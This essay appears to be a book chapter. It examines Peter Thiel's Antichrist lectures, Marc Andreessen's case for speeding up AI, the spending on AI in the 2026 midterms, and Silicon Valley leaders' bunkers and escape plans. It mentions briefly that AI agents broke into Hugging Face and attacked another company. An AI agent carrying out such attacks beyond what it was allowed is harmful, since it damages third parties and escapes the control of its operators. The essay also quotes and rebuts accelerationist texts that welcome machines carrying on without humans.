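Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both fear what AI may do, but Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, two of Silicon Valley's most influential investors, are more afraid of what people may do to stop it. Thiel thinks fear of a catastrophe could persuade humanity to accept a tyrannical world government, which he calls the Antichrist. Andreessen, whose objection is secular, believes that every delay in building AI kills people the technology would have saved. If either man is right, the people calling for caution are bringing disaster closer.

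### "Peace and safety"

Thiel, a Protestant, has lectured on the Antichrist for about three years, mostly to invited audiences. He gave four talks in San Francisco in September 2025, four in Rome in March 2026 and four in Nashville that autumn. Recordings of the San Francisco and Nashville talks leaked, but he had already explained most of his argument publicly in two interviews for the Hoover Institution in October 2024.

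In 1900 the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov wrote a novella in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world as a great humanitarian. A few years later the English priest Robert Hugh Benson wrote a novel with a similar villain. Thiel argues that neither explained convincingly why the whole world would submit, and he thinks the atomic bomb supplied the reason. Before 1945 hardly anybody believed that people could destroy the world, but since then an ambitious ruler has been able to talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to prevent it. St Paul warned the Thessalonians that destruction would come while people were saying "peace and safety", and Thiel takes those words as the Antichrist's slogan. He says the promise would have been much less persuasive in 1750, because the alternative was not the end of the world.

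Thiel uses "Antichrist" for a person, a type or a system, but he mainly fears a totalitarian world state. No rival could check it, its people would have no other country to flee to, and he thinks nobody could ever reverse it. He also told the Hoover Institution that he suspects its taxes would be high. To prevent dangerous AI, it would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere.

Thiel doesn't claim that AI is safe. He said in 2024 that effective altruists were winning Silicon Valley's argument about AI because it had dangerous uses that nobody fully understood. But he thinks stopping would be worse. In an economy that doesn't grow, people can gain only at one another's expense, so he expects their politics to turn nasty and autocratic. He believes fear of technology has slowed progress in most fields outside computing since about 1970. A world government might also fail to control AI, so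 that people lose their freedom and the AI "still goes mad". He therefore wants a narrow path between Armageddon and the Antichrist, but he says little about what it would involve. In San Francisco he declined to offer a "systematic formula", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*.

Thiel ranks the Antichrist above the other dangers because nobody else worries about it, which is an odd reason. Neglect may justify more research, as effective altruists often say of their own causes, but a danger doesn't become likelier because people ignore it. The history since 1945 is a better test, and it mostly counts against him. In 1946, when "one world or none" was a popular slogan, the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work and punish violators. The Soviet Union refused. The two countries then spent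 four decades in real fear of annihilation and built tens of thousands of warheads. They ended up with treaties and inspectors, but no world government. Thiel credits American anti-communism for that. If he is right, rivalry between frightened states is a strong barrier to a world government, and America and China are strong rivals now.

### The force that holds it back

In his second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul says that something is restraining the "lawless one" until the proper time. The Greek word for this restrainer is *katechon*, and the Church has never defined it. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, turned it into a political idea, a power that holds off chaos and the end of history. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, Thiel learned of Schmitt's ideas decades ago from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver.

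Thiel has found the katechon in the better side of the Roman Empire, in Metternich, the Austrian statesman who tried to keep order in Europe after Napoleon, and in Cold War anti-communism. Today he finds it in the United States. But he admitted in a lecture, quoted in The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, that anything "not powerful enough to potentially become the Antichrist" would probably make a poor katechon, and he called America the natural candidate for both roles.

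That admission leaves Thiel without a way to tell a protector from a tyrant until it is too late. Anthropic, which builds what it fears to restrain more reckless companies, has the same problem on a smaller scale, but its founders did at least design some checks on themselves. Thiel's check on America is the presidential election, which he says matters so much because the president might be either a protector or a tyrant.

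Palaver, who studied Schmitt as a critic, has described the katechon as a way of containing violence with more violence. That description is awkward for Thiel, whose main teacher, the Stanford scholar René Girard, spent his career showing how societies make their own violence look sacred. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that Girard's work could never justify treating a state's force as holy. The sequel, *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II*, points out that in Paul's letter the purpose of the restraint is to let the lawless one appear at the right time. On that reading, Paul never promised that a great power could keep the lawless one away for good.

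### Are Bostrom and Yudkowsky asking for a world government?

In San Francisco, Thiel named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who, he said, argue for world government to stop science. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes him to mean that they serve the Antichrist without knowing it. Thiel's foundation had earlier given Yudkowsky's institute more than $1 million, and the Singularity Summit, which Thiel helped to start, led to his early investment in DeepMind.

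Thiel has a fair case against Bostrom's 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom imagined an invention that would let almost any small group cause mass destruction, and argued that it would probably devastate the world unless there were extremely effective policing and effective global governance. In one version of that policing, which goes further than Thiel's remark about keystrokes, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors all day.

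But Bostrom was working out what such a world would need, not claiming that people already live in one, and he warned that the same system could help a despot. His 2002 paper on existential risks had also listed a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among the ways humanity might lose its future. In 2024, Thiel told Hoover that he would like to "throw in one more existential risk", and named totalitarian world government. Bostrom had thus long worried about both dangers, as Thiel asks people to do.

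The description fits Yudkowsky less well. He wants governments to ban the training of more powerful AI by treaty, track the chips and, as he wrote in *Time* in 2023, be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the ban. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips without international monitoring. Such a treaty would require intrusive inspections and a credible threat of force, but it would leave separate states in place, as the nuclear treaties did. Yudkowsky also doesn't want to stop all science, and he is enthusiastic about most other technology, including research to make people more intelligent.

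Thiel could reply that this ban would have no end date and would bind countries that never agreed to it, and that inspectors with so much power would find other uses for it. These are real drawbacks, but how much they should count depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects extinction might accept much worse than permanent inspection. In 2024, however, Thiel put AI on a par with the internet of the late 1990s, and someone who expects another internet has no reason to accept such inspection.

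### The quarrel with the popes

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May 2026, said that AI "must be disarmed" and called for more international regulation. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel, in Aspen that summer, accused the pope of "working for the Chinese Communists". Thiel reasoned that some Americans would listen to the pope but hardly anyone in China would, so the encyclical would slow only the American side of the AI race.

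This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. The proposal can't lead to a world government if China ignores the pope, and it doesn't slow only America if China agrees. If Thiel replied that a slower America would lose and China would then rule the world, he would be describing Aschenbrenner's fear of a Chinese victory, which has little to do with people who promise peace.

Thiel also said in Nashville that Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI to distract people from the sexual abuse of children by priests. *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter friendly to the pope, responds that Leo named AI as a priority two days after his election in May 2025. That early date makes it unlikely that he turned to AI later to change the subject.

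*The Pope and the Antichrist*, an essay that Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in First Things in July 2026, says much less about AI than its reputation suggests. It mentions AI once, in a list of things that frighten the young. Lichtenberg presents it as a portrait of the people who regulate technology and the climate, but that description fits the lectures better. The essay is about Pope Benedict XVI, who, Thiel and Wolfe argue, believed he was living in the end times and only hinted at it. They think his hints pointed to Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped that agreement among religions would bring world peace. They also suggest that Benedict may have kept quiet because he feared his predictions would be self-fulfilling, a risk that Thiel evidently thought worth taking.

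His visit to Rome had annoyed many Catholics. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, published an essay called "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?", according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. Benanti accused Thiel of a political heresy "against the liberal consensus", a phrase Thiel quotes back at him. Thiel thinks that consensus is failing, so he can accept the description.

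David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, makes a more damaging objection. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that he considers the lectures "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview" with Greek and footnotes added. American Christians have talked about the end times for centuries, from the revivals of the 1700s to the *Left Behind* novels. This history contradicts Thiel's claim that nobody discusses the Antichrist, which was his reason for putting this danger first. Gibson also thinks that Benedict was writing about the future of the Church, not the approach of the end times. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* disagrees and finds the essay's evidence about Benedict convincing, but we can learn very little about AI from even a pope's private forebodings.

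### Douthat's question

Palantir, which Thiel co-founded in 2003, sells software that lets armies, police forces and immigration authorities combine and search their data. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who had come to power by promising safety would welcome such tools. He said it would be ironic if Thiel, who publicly worried about the Antichrist, hastened his arrival. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. He then repeated his argument that the world had already submitted to half a century of excessive caution, and did not explain what would stop a tyrant from using Palantir's software.

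A defender could make the usual argument that other firms would sell governments similar software and that a free country needs good intelligence to resist its enemies. Thiel went further in an essay for a 2004 conference, where he recommended secret cooperation among the world's intelligence services, instead of the United Nations, as the way to a global American peace. He seems to worry more about who might run worldwide surveillance than about the surveillance itself.

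Douthat also asked Thiel whether he wanted the human race to endure, and Thiel said yes only after a pause so long that it became famous. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic Christian reading, attributes the pause to his belief that people who fear too much for their survival will trade away their freedom. A pause in an interview is poor evidence of anything, and his work on Palantir deserves more attention.

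Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a criticism from the right, asks why the Antichrist would stop technology. Thiel said in San Francisco that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". But new inventions usually strengthen the ruler who controls them, so a world tyrant would have good reason to want more. A tyrant might also gain world power by winning the AI race, as Musk feared DeepMind would and Aschenbrenner fears China will. If they are right, the race that Thiel wants America to win could produce a single world power more easily than a treaty would.

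Thiel's premise also gives him a reason to want some safeguards. He says that frightened people will accept drastic control, and a deadly AI accident would frighten them far more than an essay by Bostrom. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, yet it helped persuade Dario Amodei to advocate common limits on the pace of AI. Modest rules that prevented the first disaster might therefore also prevent the panic that Thiel dreads. Lichtenberg complains that talk of legionnaires makes such a discussion impossible, because nobody can usefully debate the details of a rule with people who regard all regulators as helpers of the Antichrist.

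### Sincere and convenient

Lichtenberg's main accusation is that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, and the overlap is large. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested in OpenAI and helped lead Anthropic's funding round of February 2026. In his third San Francisco lecture, Thiel described tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of bank payments as features of an "Antichrist-like system" and complained that it had become hard to hide money. In January 2026 he gave $3 million to groups fighting a proposed California tax on billionaires, according to International Business Times' *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist in Rome Lectures*.

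Other facts count against greed as the whole explanation. Thiel was drawing on Girard and Schmitt more than twenty years ago, long before anyone proposed licensing AI models. Another of his funds sold its stake in Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, when he was lecturing in San Francisco, so he wasn't simply promoting AI shares he held. He could also have asked for lighter regulation without quarrelling with the pope.

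Thiel's friend Joe Lonsdale, another founder of Palantir, tells sceptics to "consider the source". His *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. Spotting companies and candidates early is a reason to hear Thiel out, but it does little to qualify him to interpret St Paul. Thiel most likely believes what he says. He also has fewer reasons than most people to look for mistakes in it, since it implies that the rules he would have disliked anyway are spiritually dangerous.

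### Andreessen and the cost of delay

In one lecture Thiel joked that Marc Andreessen could not be the Antichrist, because "the Antichrist is popular". Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, four months after the essay in which he compared worried chief executives to bootleggers. In the manifesto he argues that nearly all human progress comes from technology and markets. He describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, under names that include existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics. He also says that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder".

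The manifesto lists two pseudonymous advocates of effective accelerationism among its heroes, one of them Guillaume Verdon. His movement's founding texts are stranger than Andreessen's. They describe life and intelligence as products of a physical tendency to capture and use more energy, and conclude that people should help it along. They also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so machines could continue the process without us. The two arguments for speed therefore have different aims, which matters to a reader who wants AI to cure her children. The physics doesn't support either argument, because the existence of a natural tendency is not a reason to assist it.

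The argument about lives is much better. Excessive fear of a technology, such as nuclear power, can kill. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal replaced some of the power and polluted the air. Nobody sees those victims, and no regulator is blamed for their deaths. AI that sped up medical research could save many more people, so a regulator who delays it for no good reason does serious harm.

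About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6.2 million more deaths. But if that delay also lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,300, it would save more lives than it lost, even if future generations count for nothing. If AI would prevent all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by about one in 130. The accelerationists are right that a delay saves no one if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

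The strongest case for haste along these lines comes from Bostrom, one of the people Thiel called legionnaires. In a paper of early 2026, he considered only the interests of people now alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. Under many of his assumptions, it made sense to accept a substantial risk and move quickly towards superintelligence, then perhaps pause briefly before using it fully. His argument for speed depends on quantifying the risk of extinction and comparing it with the benefits.

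Andreessen never makes that comparison in his manifesto, because he assumes there is no risk of irreversible loss. Trial and error works for most inventions, since engineers can study a crashed aeroplane and build a better one, but it can't correct a mistake that kills everybody. Andreessen dismissed the risk in the June essay, writing that AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive and want to kill people than a toaster will. That answers a fear of machines that hate us, which few researchers hold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be alive or hate anybody to attack another company. Thiel does take irreversible losses seriously, although the one he fears most is a world government.

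### Money in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million promised for the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Other early backers included Lonsdale, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. By the end of the year the group said it had raised $125 million. It supports candidates in both parties who want a single, light set of federal rules for AI instead of separate state laws.

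Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on the safety of frontier models and was running for Congress. An affiliate's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use, even though one of Palantir's founders was funding Leading the Future. The attack had nothing to do with AI safety. Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Andreessen Horowitz also funded. Fairshake spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, and its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Such a group can succeed without changing many votes, because a politician who has watched it spend millions against a colleague may decide not to propose a similar law.

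Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups and owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it would profit from lighter rules. So would Brockman, who owns a large stake in OpenAI. On the other side, Anthropic, which also has a financial interest in the outcome, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Voters would have had trouble finding a well-funded campaign on the subject whose backers had no financial stake in it.

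The suspicion that money distorts judgement therefore applies at least as well to the optimists as to the founders who fear AI. Amodei's request that the industry slow down could cost his company revenue, so it is some evidence of what he believes. Andreessen's beliefs and his firm's profits both favour fewer rules, and nobody can tell from his words which of them drives his position. His opposition to licences for the largest models may go against his stake in OpenAI, but it suits his many start-ups. Thiel might have sold Nvidia simply because he thought the price was too high.

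If self-interest has misled the pessimists, people will get some medicines late and governments can repeal the rules when they notice the mistake, but if it has misled Andreessen, humanity may not survive to correct the error. Thiel would object that nobody could repeal a world state either. That is a good argument for keeping rules on AI narrow and giving them an expiry date, but a much weaker argument for having no rules at all.

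## Shelters and escape plans

Peter Thiel fears a world state partly because nobody could flee from it, and he has arranged a refuge for himself in New Zealand. The country made him a citizen in 2011, although he had spent only 12 days there, and he later bought a large estate on the South Island. Several people who build AI have also prepared for a collapse. Critics see these preparations as an admission that the builders know AI is dangerous and plan to be elsewhere when it goes wrong.

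### What is on record

Sam Altman described his preparations to the *New Yorker* in 2016. Fortune (2023) repeats his list, which includes guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks, potassium iodide (which protects against radioactive iodine) and land at Big Sur on the Californian coast. In the passage SFist (2016) quotes, the threats are a lethal synthetic virus first, then an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources. If a pandemic came, he planned to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

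In March 2020, New Zealand responded to the Covid-19 pandemic by closing its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel could still have entered, but Altman would have had to leave before the border closed, when few people knew how bad the pandemic would get.

Thiel's plans for the estate are less sinister than their reputation suggests. The public plans showed a luxury lodge for about two dozen guests, set into a hillside. The local council refused permission in 2022 because of the effect on the landscape. Dupré (2025) says in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses, but the best evidence for that is still Altman's remark about a pandemic.

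Mark Zuckerberg has built something closer to a bunker. *Wired* reported in 2023 that his compound in Hawaii would include an underground space of about 5,000 square feet. Life.ru's retelling of a *Der Spiegel* article, *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису*, mentions a blast-resistant door. Zuckerberg calls it "a little shelter". He has never been prominent among those who expect AI to cause extinction, so he is a poor example of someone hiding from his own invention.

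Ilya Sutskever spoke of building a bunker, but none exists. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that he told OpenAI researchers in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." By her account, he wanted to protect the scientists from governments that might fight over the technology. He apparently had human enemies in mind, and a bunker might protect against them.

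The most quoted figure is a guess by Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who had not surveyed anyone. He told the journalist Evan Osnos that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). He added that the decision overlapped with buying a holiday home. One estate agent quoted in NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* said none of his rich clients claimed to be preparing for the end of the world. Clients who were preparing might not have told him.

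Osnos had better evidence from people who described their own preparations. Quartz notes that Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had laser eye surgery because glasses might be hard to replace, and that the investor Marvin Liao took up archery. Tim Chang, another investor, told Osnos that his friends compared backup plans over dinner (quoted in Longreads, 2017). These interviews show that such preparation was fashionable, but not how common it was.

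### From looking at land to buying bunkers

In late September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some early Anthropic employees had looked into buying remote land in the United States as a refuge in case AI got out of control. *Apocalyptic and Buried* (2026), a humorous column in Il Foglio, relays more details from the report. Employees traded scenarios and advice in a private Slack channel and took "Things will never be chill again" as a motto. At a shared workspace in Berkeley, groups discussed islands, iodine tablets and shielded bunkers in the desert.

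The story grew as other outlets repeated it. The Israeli site ynet first says that employees looked into a purchase, but by the end it says that engineers chose to build themselves bunkers. The headline of The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) says that tech workers are buying bunkers. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) says that employees are now planning a hidden refuge. An AI model wrote the article, according to a notice on the page. It also includes what it presents as the company's reply, that more than 3,500 employees hold a variety of views. None of these accounts identifies a plot of land that anyone bought.

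The evidence for celebrity shelters is weaker still. RadarOnline's *Tom Cruise, Gwyneth Paltrow and More Stars Set 'Survival Plans'* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its claims about Cruise's several bunkers and the Third World War shelters of Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner. When it quotes Jenner on the subject, she is talking only about earthquakes, and the supplies she lists are fire extinguishers, backpacks, torches and water.

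### Rushkoff and the five rich men

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff made the best-known argument against such plans in *Survival of the Richest* (2022). He had agreed to speak about the future of technology, but his audience of five wealthy men did not want a talk. RTÉ's *The ultra rich are spending big to prepare for a major disaster* recounts that they asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would be safer, and whether to worry more about climate change or biological warfare. One asked how to keep control of his guards once money had lost its value. The men discussed locking the food supply so that only they could open it, and using collars to discipline the guards.

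Rushkoff advised the men to treat their guards well now, and then to treat everyone else well too, since that would make a collapse less likely. They were amused. He thinks they wanted enough money to protect themselves from the damage they did in making it, and he compares this to building a car that can outrun its own exhaust. In an earlier Guardian essay, *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse*, he traced the attitude to the commercial internet, saying people came to see the digital future as something to predict and bet on, like the price of cotton, and stopped thinking of it as something they were making.

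The anecdote has one witness and involves five anonymous people, whom Rushkoff placed in the world of hedge funds, not AI laboratories. Fatalism could also explain it. Someone who thinks collapse is coming whatever he does will buy a shelter and neglect prevention, but the shelter does not cause the neglect. Altman had concluded in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and someone who believes that may prepare for the worst without feeling any safer. If so, taking away his shelter would change nothing, and critics would need to argue with his fatalism instead.

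Some of Rushkoff's complaint does not depend on the psychology. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, called prepping "a moral miscalculation" in Osnos's article, *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017). When friends worry about mobs with pitchforks, he asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. According to Naked Capitalism (2017), Robert Johnson, an economist who had worked in hedge funds, saw his peers' hideaways as a sign of a deeper crisis. He told Osnos that a fairer distribution of income would calm people down. In *To Billionaire Doomsday Preppers*, the Institute for Policy Studies urges the rich to invest in the resilience of whole communities. These are good uses of money, but most billionaires could pay for them and a bunker as well.

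### When protection weakens prevention

A shelter creates moral hazard only if its owner believes it works and his own conduct affects the risk. An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad for a laboratory's chief executive as losing $1 billion, counting his life and his family. Delaying a product would cost him $8 million. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it is worth $10 million to him, so he delays. The table shows how a shelter changes this calculation.

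| Disaster | Share of his loss he thinks the shelter would prevent | Fall in risk from the delay | Value of the delay to him | Does he delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest after AI takes jobs | 50% | 1 point | $5 million | No, because of the shelter |
| Natural pandemic | 70% | None | $0 | No, with or without it |
| Hostile superintelligence | 0% | 1 point | $10 million | Yes, with or without it |

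If the owner of a bunker trusts it to protect him, it does as much harm to efforts to prevent a catastrophe whether or not it would work.

Many shelter owners doubt that their preparations would be enough. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook manager, put generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition on five acres of an island in the Pacific Northwest. He told Osnos, as quoted in Hot Air's *Doomsday prep for the super rich* (2017), that a man alone could never hold off a roving mob and would need a local militia. A former private equity partner told Naked Capitalism that the pilot of a private jet might save his own family and leave his employer behind, and that the remedy was to promise the pilot's relatives seats. People with such worries probably realize that a stable, working society would protect them better than their escape plans.

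Almost nobody who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously expects a shelter to help. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman told a *Wall Street Journal* conference in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. People who believe that have as much reason to prevent such a disaster after buying land as before, so the charge of moral hazard fails for the catastrophe they are best known for warning about.

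The charge has more force for disasters that AI might cause without killing everyone, because an AI laboratory's conduct affects the risk and a remote, well-stocked house would help its owner. Hoffman told Osnos that some of his peers feared a backlash against Silicon Valley as AI took people's jobs. Their companies would have helped cause that backlash, and a house in New Zealand might well get them through it. *Der Spiegel*, as Life.ru retells it, says AI developers have studied a cyberattack that stops banks, power stations, water supplies and the internet at once. An engineered virus released with an AI's help is another example.

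A shelter may do little to make an executive more reckless. A purely selfish executive ignores the far larger losses of some eight billion other people, so he takes too much risk with or without a bunker. An executive who cares about those people will still care after he has protected his family, because the bunker does not protect everyone else. The shelter changes only the decisions of someone who had been careful out of fear for his own safety. There may be such people, but rules and liability would restrain them more reliably than fear.

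### Mars as insurance for the species

Elon Musk's escape plan is meant for humanity rather than for himself. He argues that humanity will eventually die out if it stays on one planet, through a war, an asteroid or something nobody foresees, and that a second civilisation on Mars would keep the species going. He says the colony would have to be able to survive if supply ships from Earth stopped coming, and has suggested that this might take a million people.

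A colony on Mars makes human extinction less likely as long as the two planets face separate dangers. If each planet has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole population to a local disaster, the chance of losing everyone falls from 10 per cent with Earth alone to 1 per cent with people on both. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a superintelligence that kills people wherever they are, the total risk is 19 per cent with Earth alone and 10.9 per cent with Mars as well, because the colony does not reduce the risk from AI.

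In 2012, Musk told Demis Hassabis that Mars could be a refuge, and Hassabis answered that AI would follow people there. Musk had no ready reply. He soon invested in DeepMind, and later said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a colony whose air and water depended on computers would be easier to attack than a village on Earth.

Other critics doubt that Mars is good insurance even against disasters confined to Earth. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith point out that Earth after a nuclear war would still be a better place to live than Mars, because it would have air, water and soil. Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that a refuge on Earth with about a hundred people might be enough to restart humanity. Mars would be safer against an asteroid large enough to sterilise Earth, but such impacts are extremely rare,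 and a self-sufficient colony is probably many decades away.

Musk's plan could create its own moral hazard. By Bostrom's arithmetic, losing the long future is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Someone who fully accepted this would have much less reason to prevent a war on Earth once a colony could survive alone, even though the war would still kill billions. This can't explain what Musk has done so far, because he founded xAI when there was no colony on Mars, and by his own account of AI, a catastrophe would kill him too.

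### Prudence, and the evidence that is missing

The owners' best defence is that preparing for disaster is normal. Quartz notes that President Kennedy encouraged Americans to build fallout shelters. In 2025 the European Commission advised households to keep supplies for 72 hours. A refuge also costs the very rich little relative to their wealth. A man with $10 billion who spends $10 million on one uses a thousandth of his wealth, the same share as a family with $200,000 that spends $200 on water, torches and tinned food. Nobody would conclude that the family expected the apocalypse or had stopped caring about its neighbours. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* reports that Hoffman compared such purchases to a safety blanket, and some of them may only reassure their owners.

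This is a good reply to the claim that a bunker proves bad faith, but a bunker could still affect its owner. Critics of Kennedy's shelters worried that the shelters would make leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war, even if those leaders acted in good faith.

Comparing people with and without shelters would reveal little about whether owning one makes people less careful. The most frightened people are likely both to buy shelters and to support safety work, so shelter owners could look more careful than their peers even if each had become less careful after buying. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time and checking whether, after the purchase, they approved riskier releases, gave less to prevention or lobbied harder against safety rules. In 2018 New Zealand barred most foreigners from buying homes, so researchers could also compare executives who bought there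 before the ban with others who tried and failed.

Nobody seems to have tested whether having a shelter makes people careless. Anthropic can't serve as a test, because its employees apparently never bought land for one and so had no protection.

Sutskever's remark comes closest to linking a shelter with a decision to release a dangerous product. He spoke of building the bunker before releasing AGI, as though it would be acceptable to release it once the scientists were safe. But within months he voted to dismiss Altman, and in 2024 he left OpenAI to found a company that promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.
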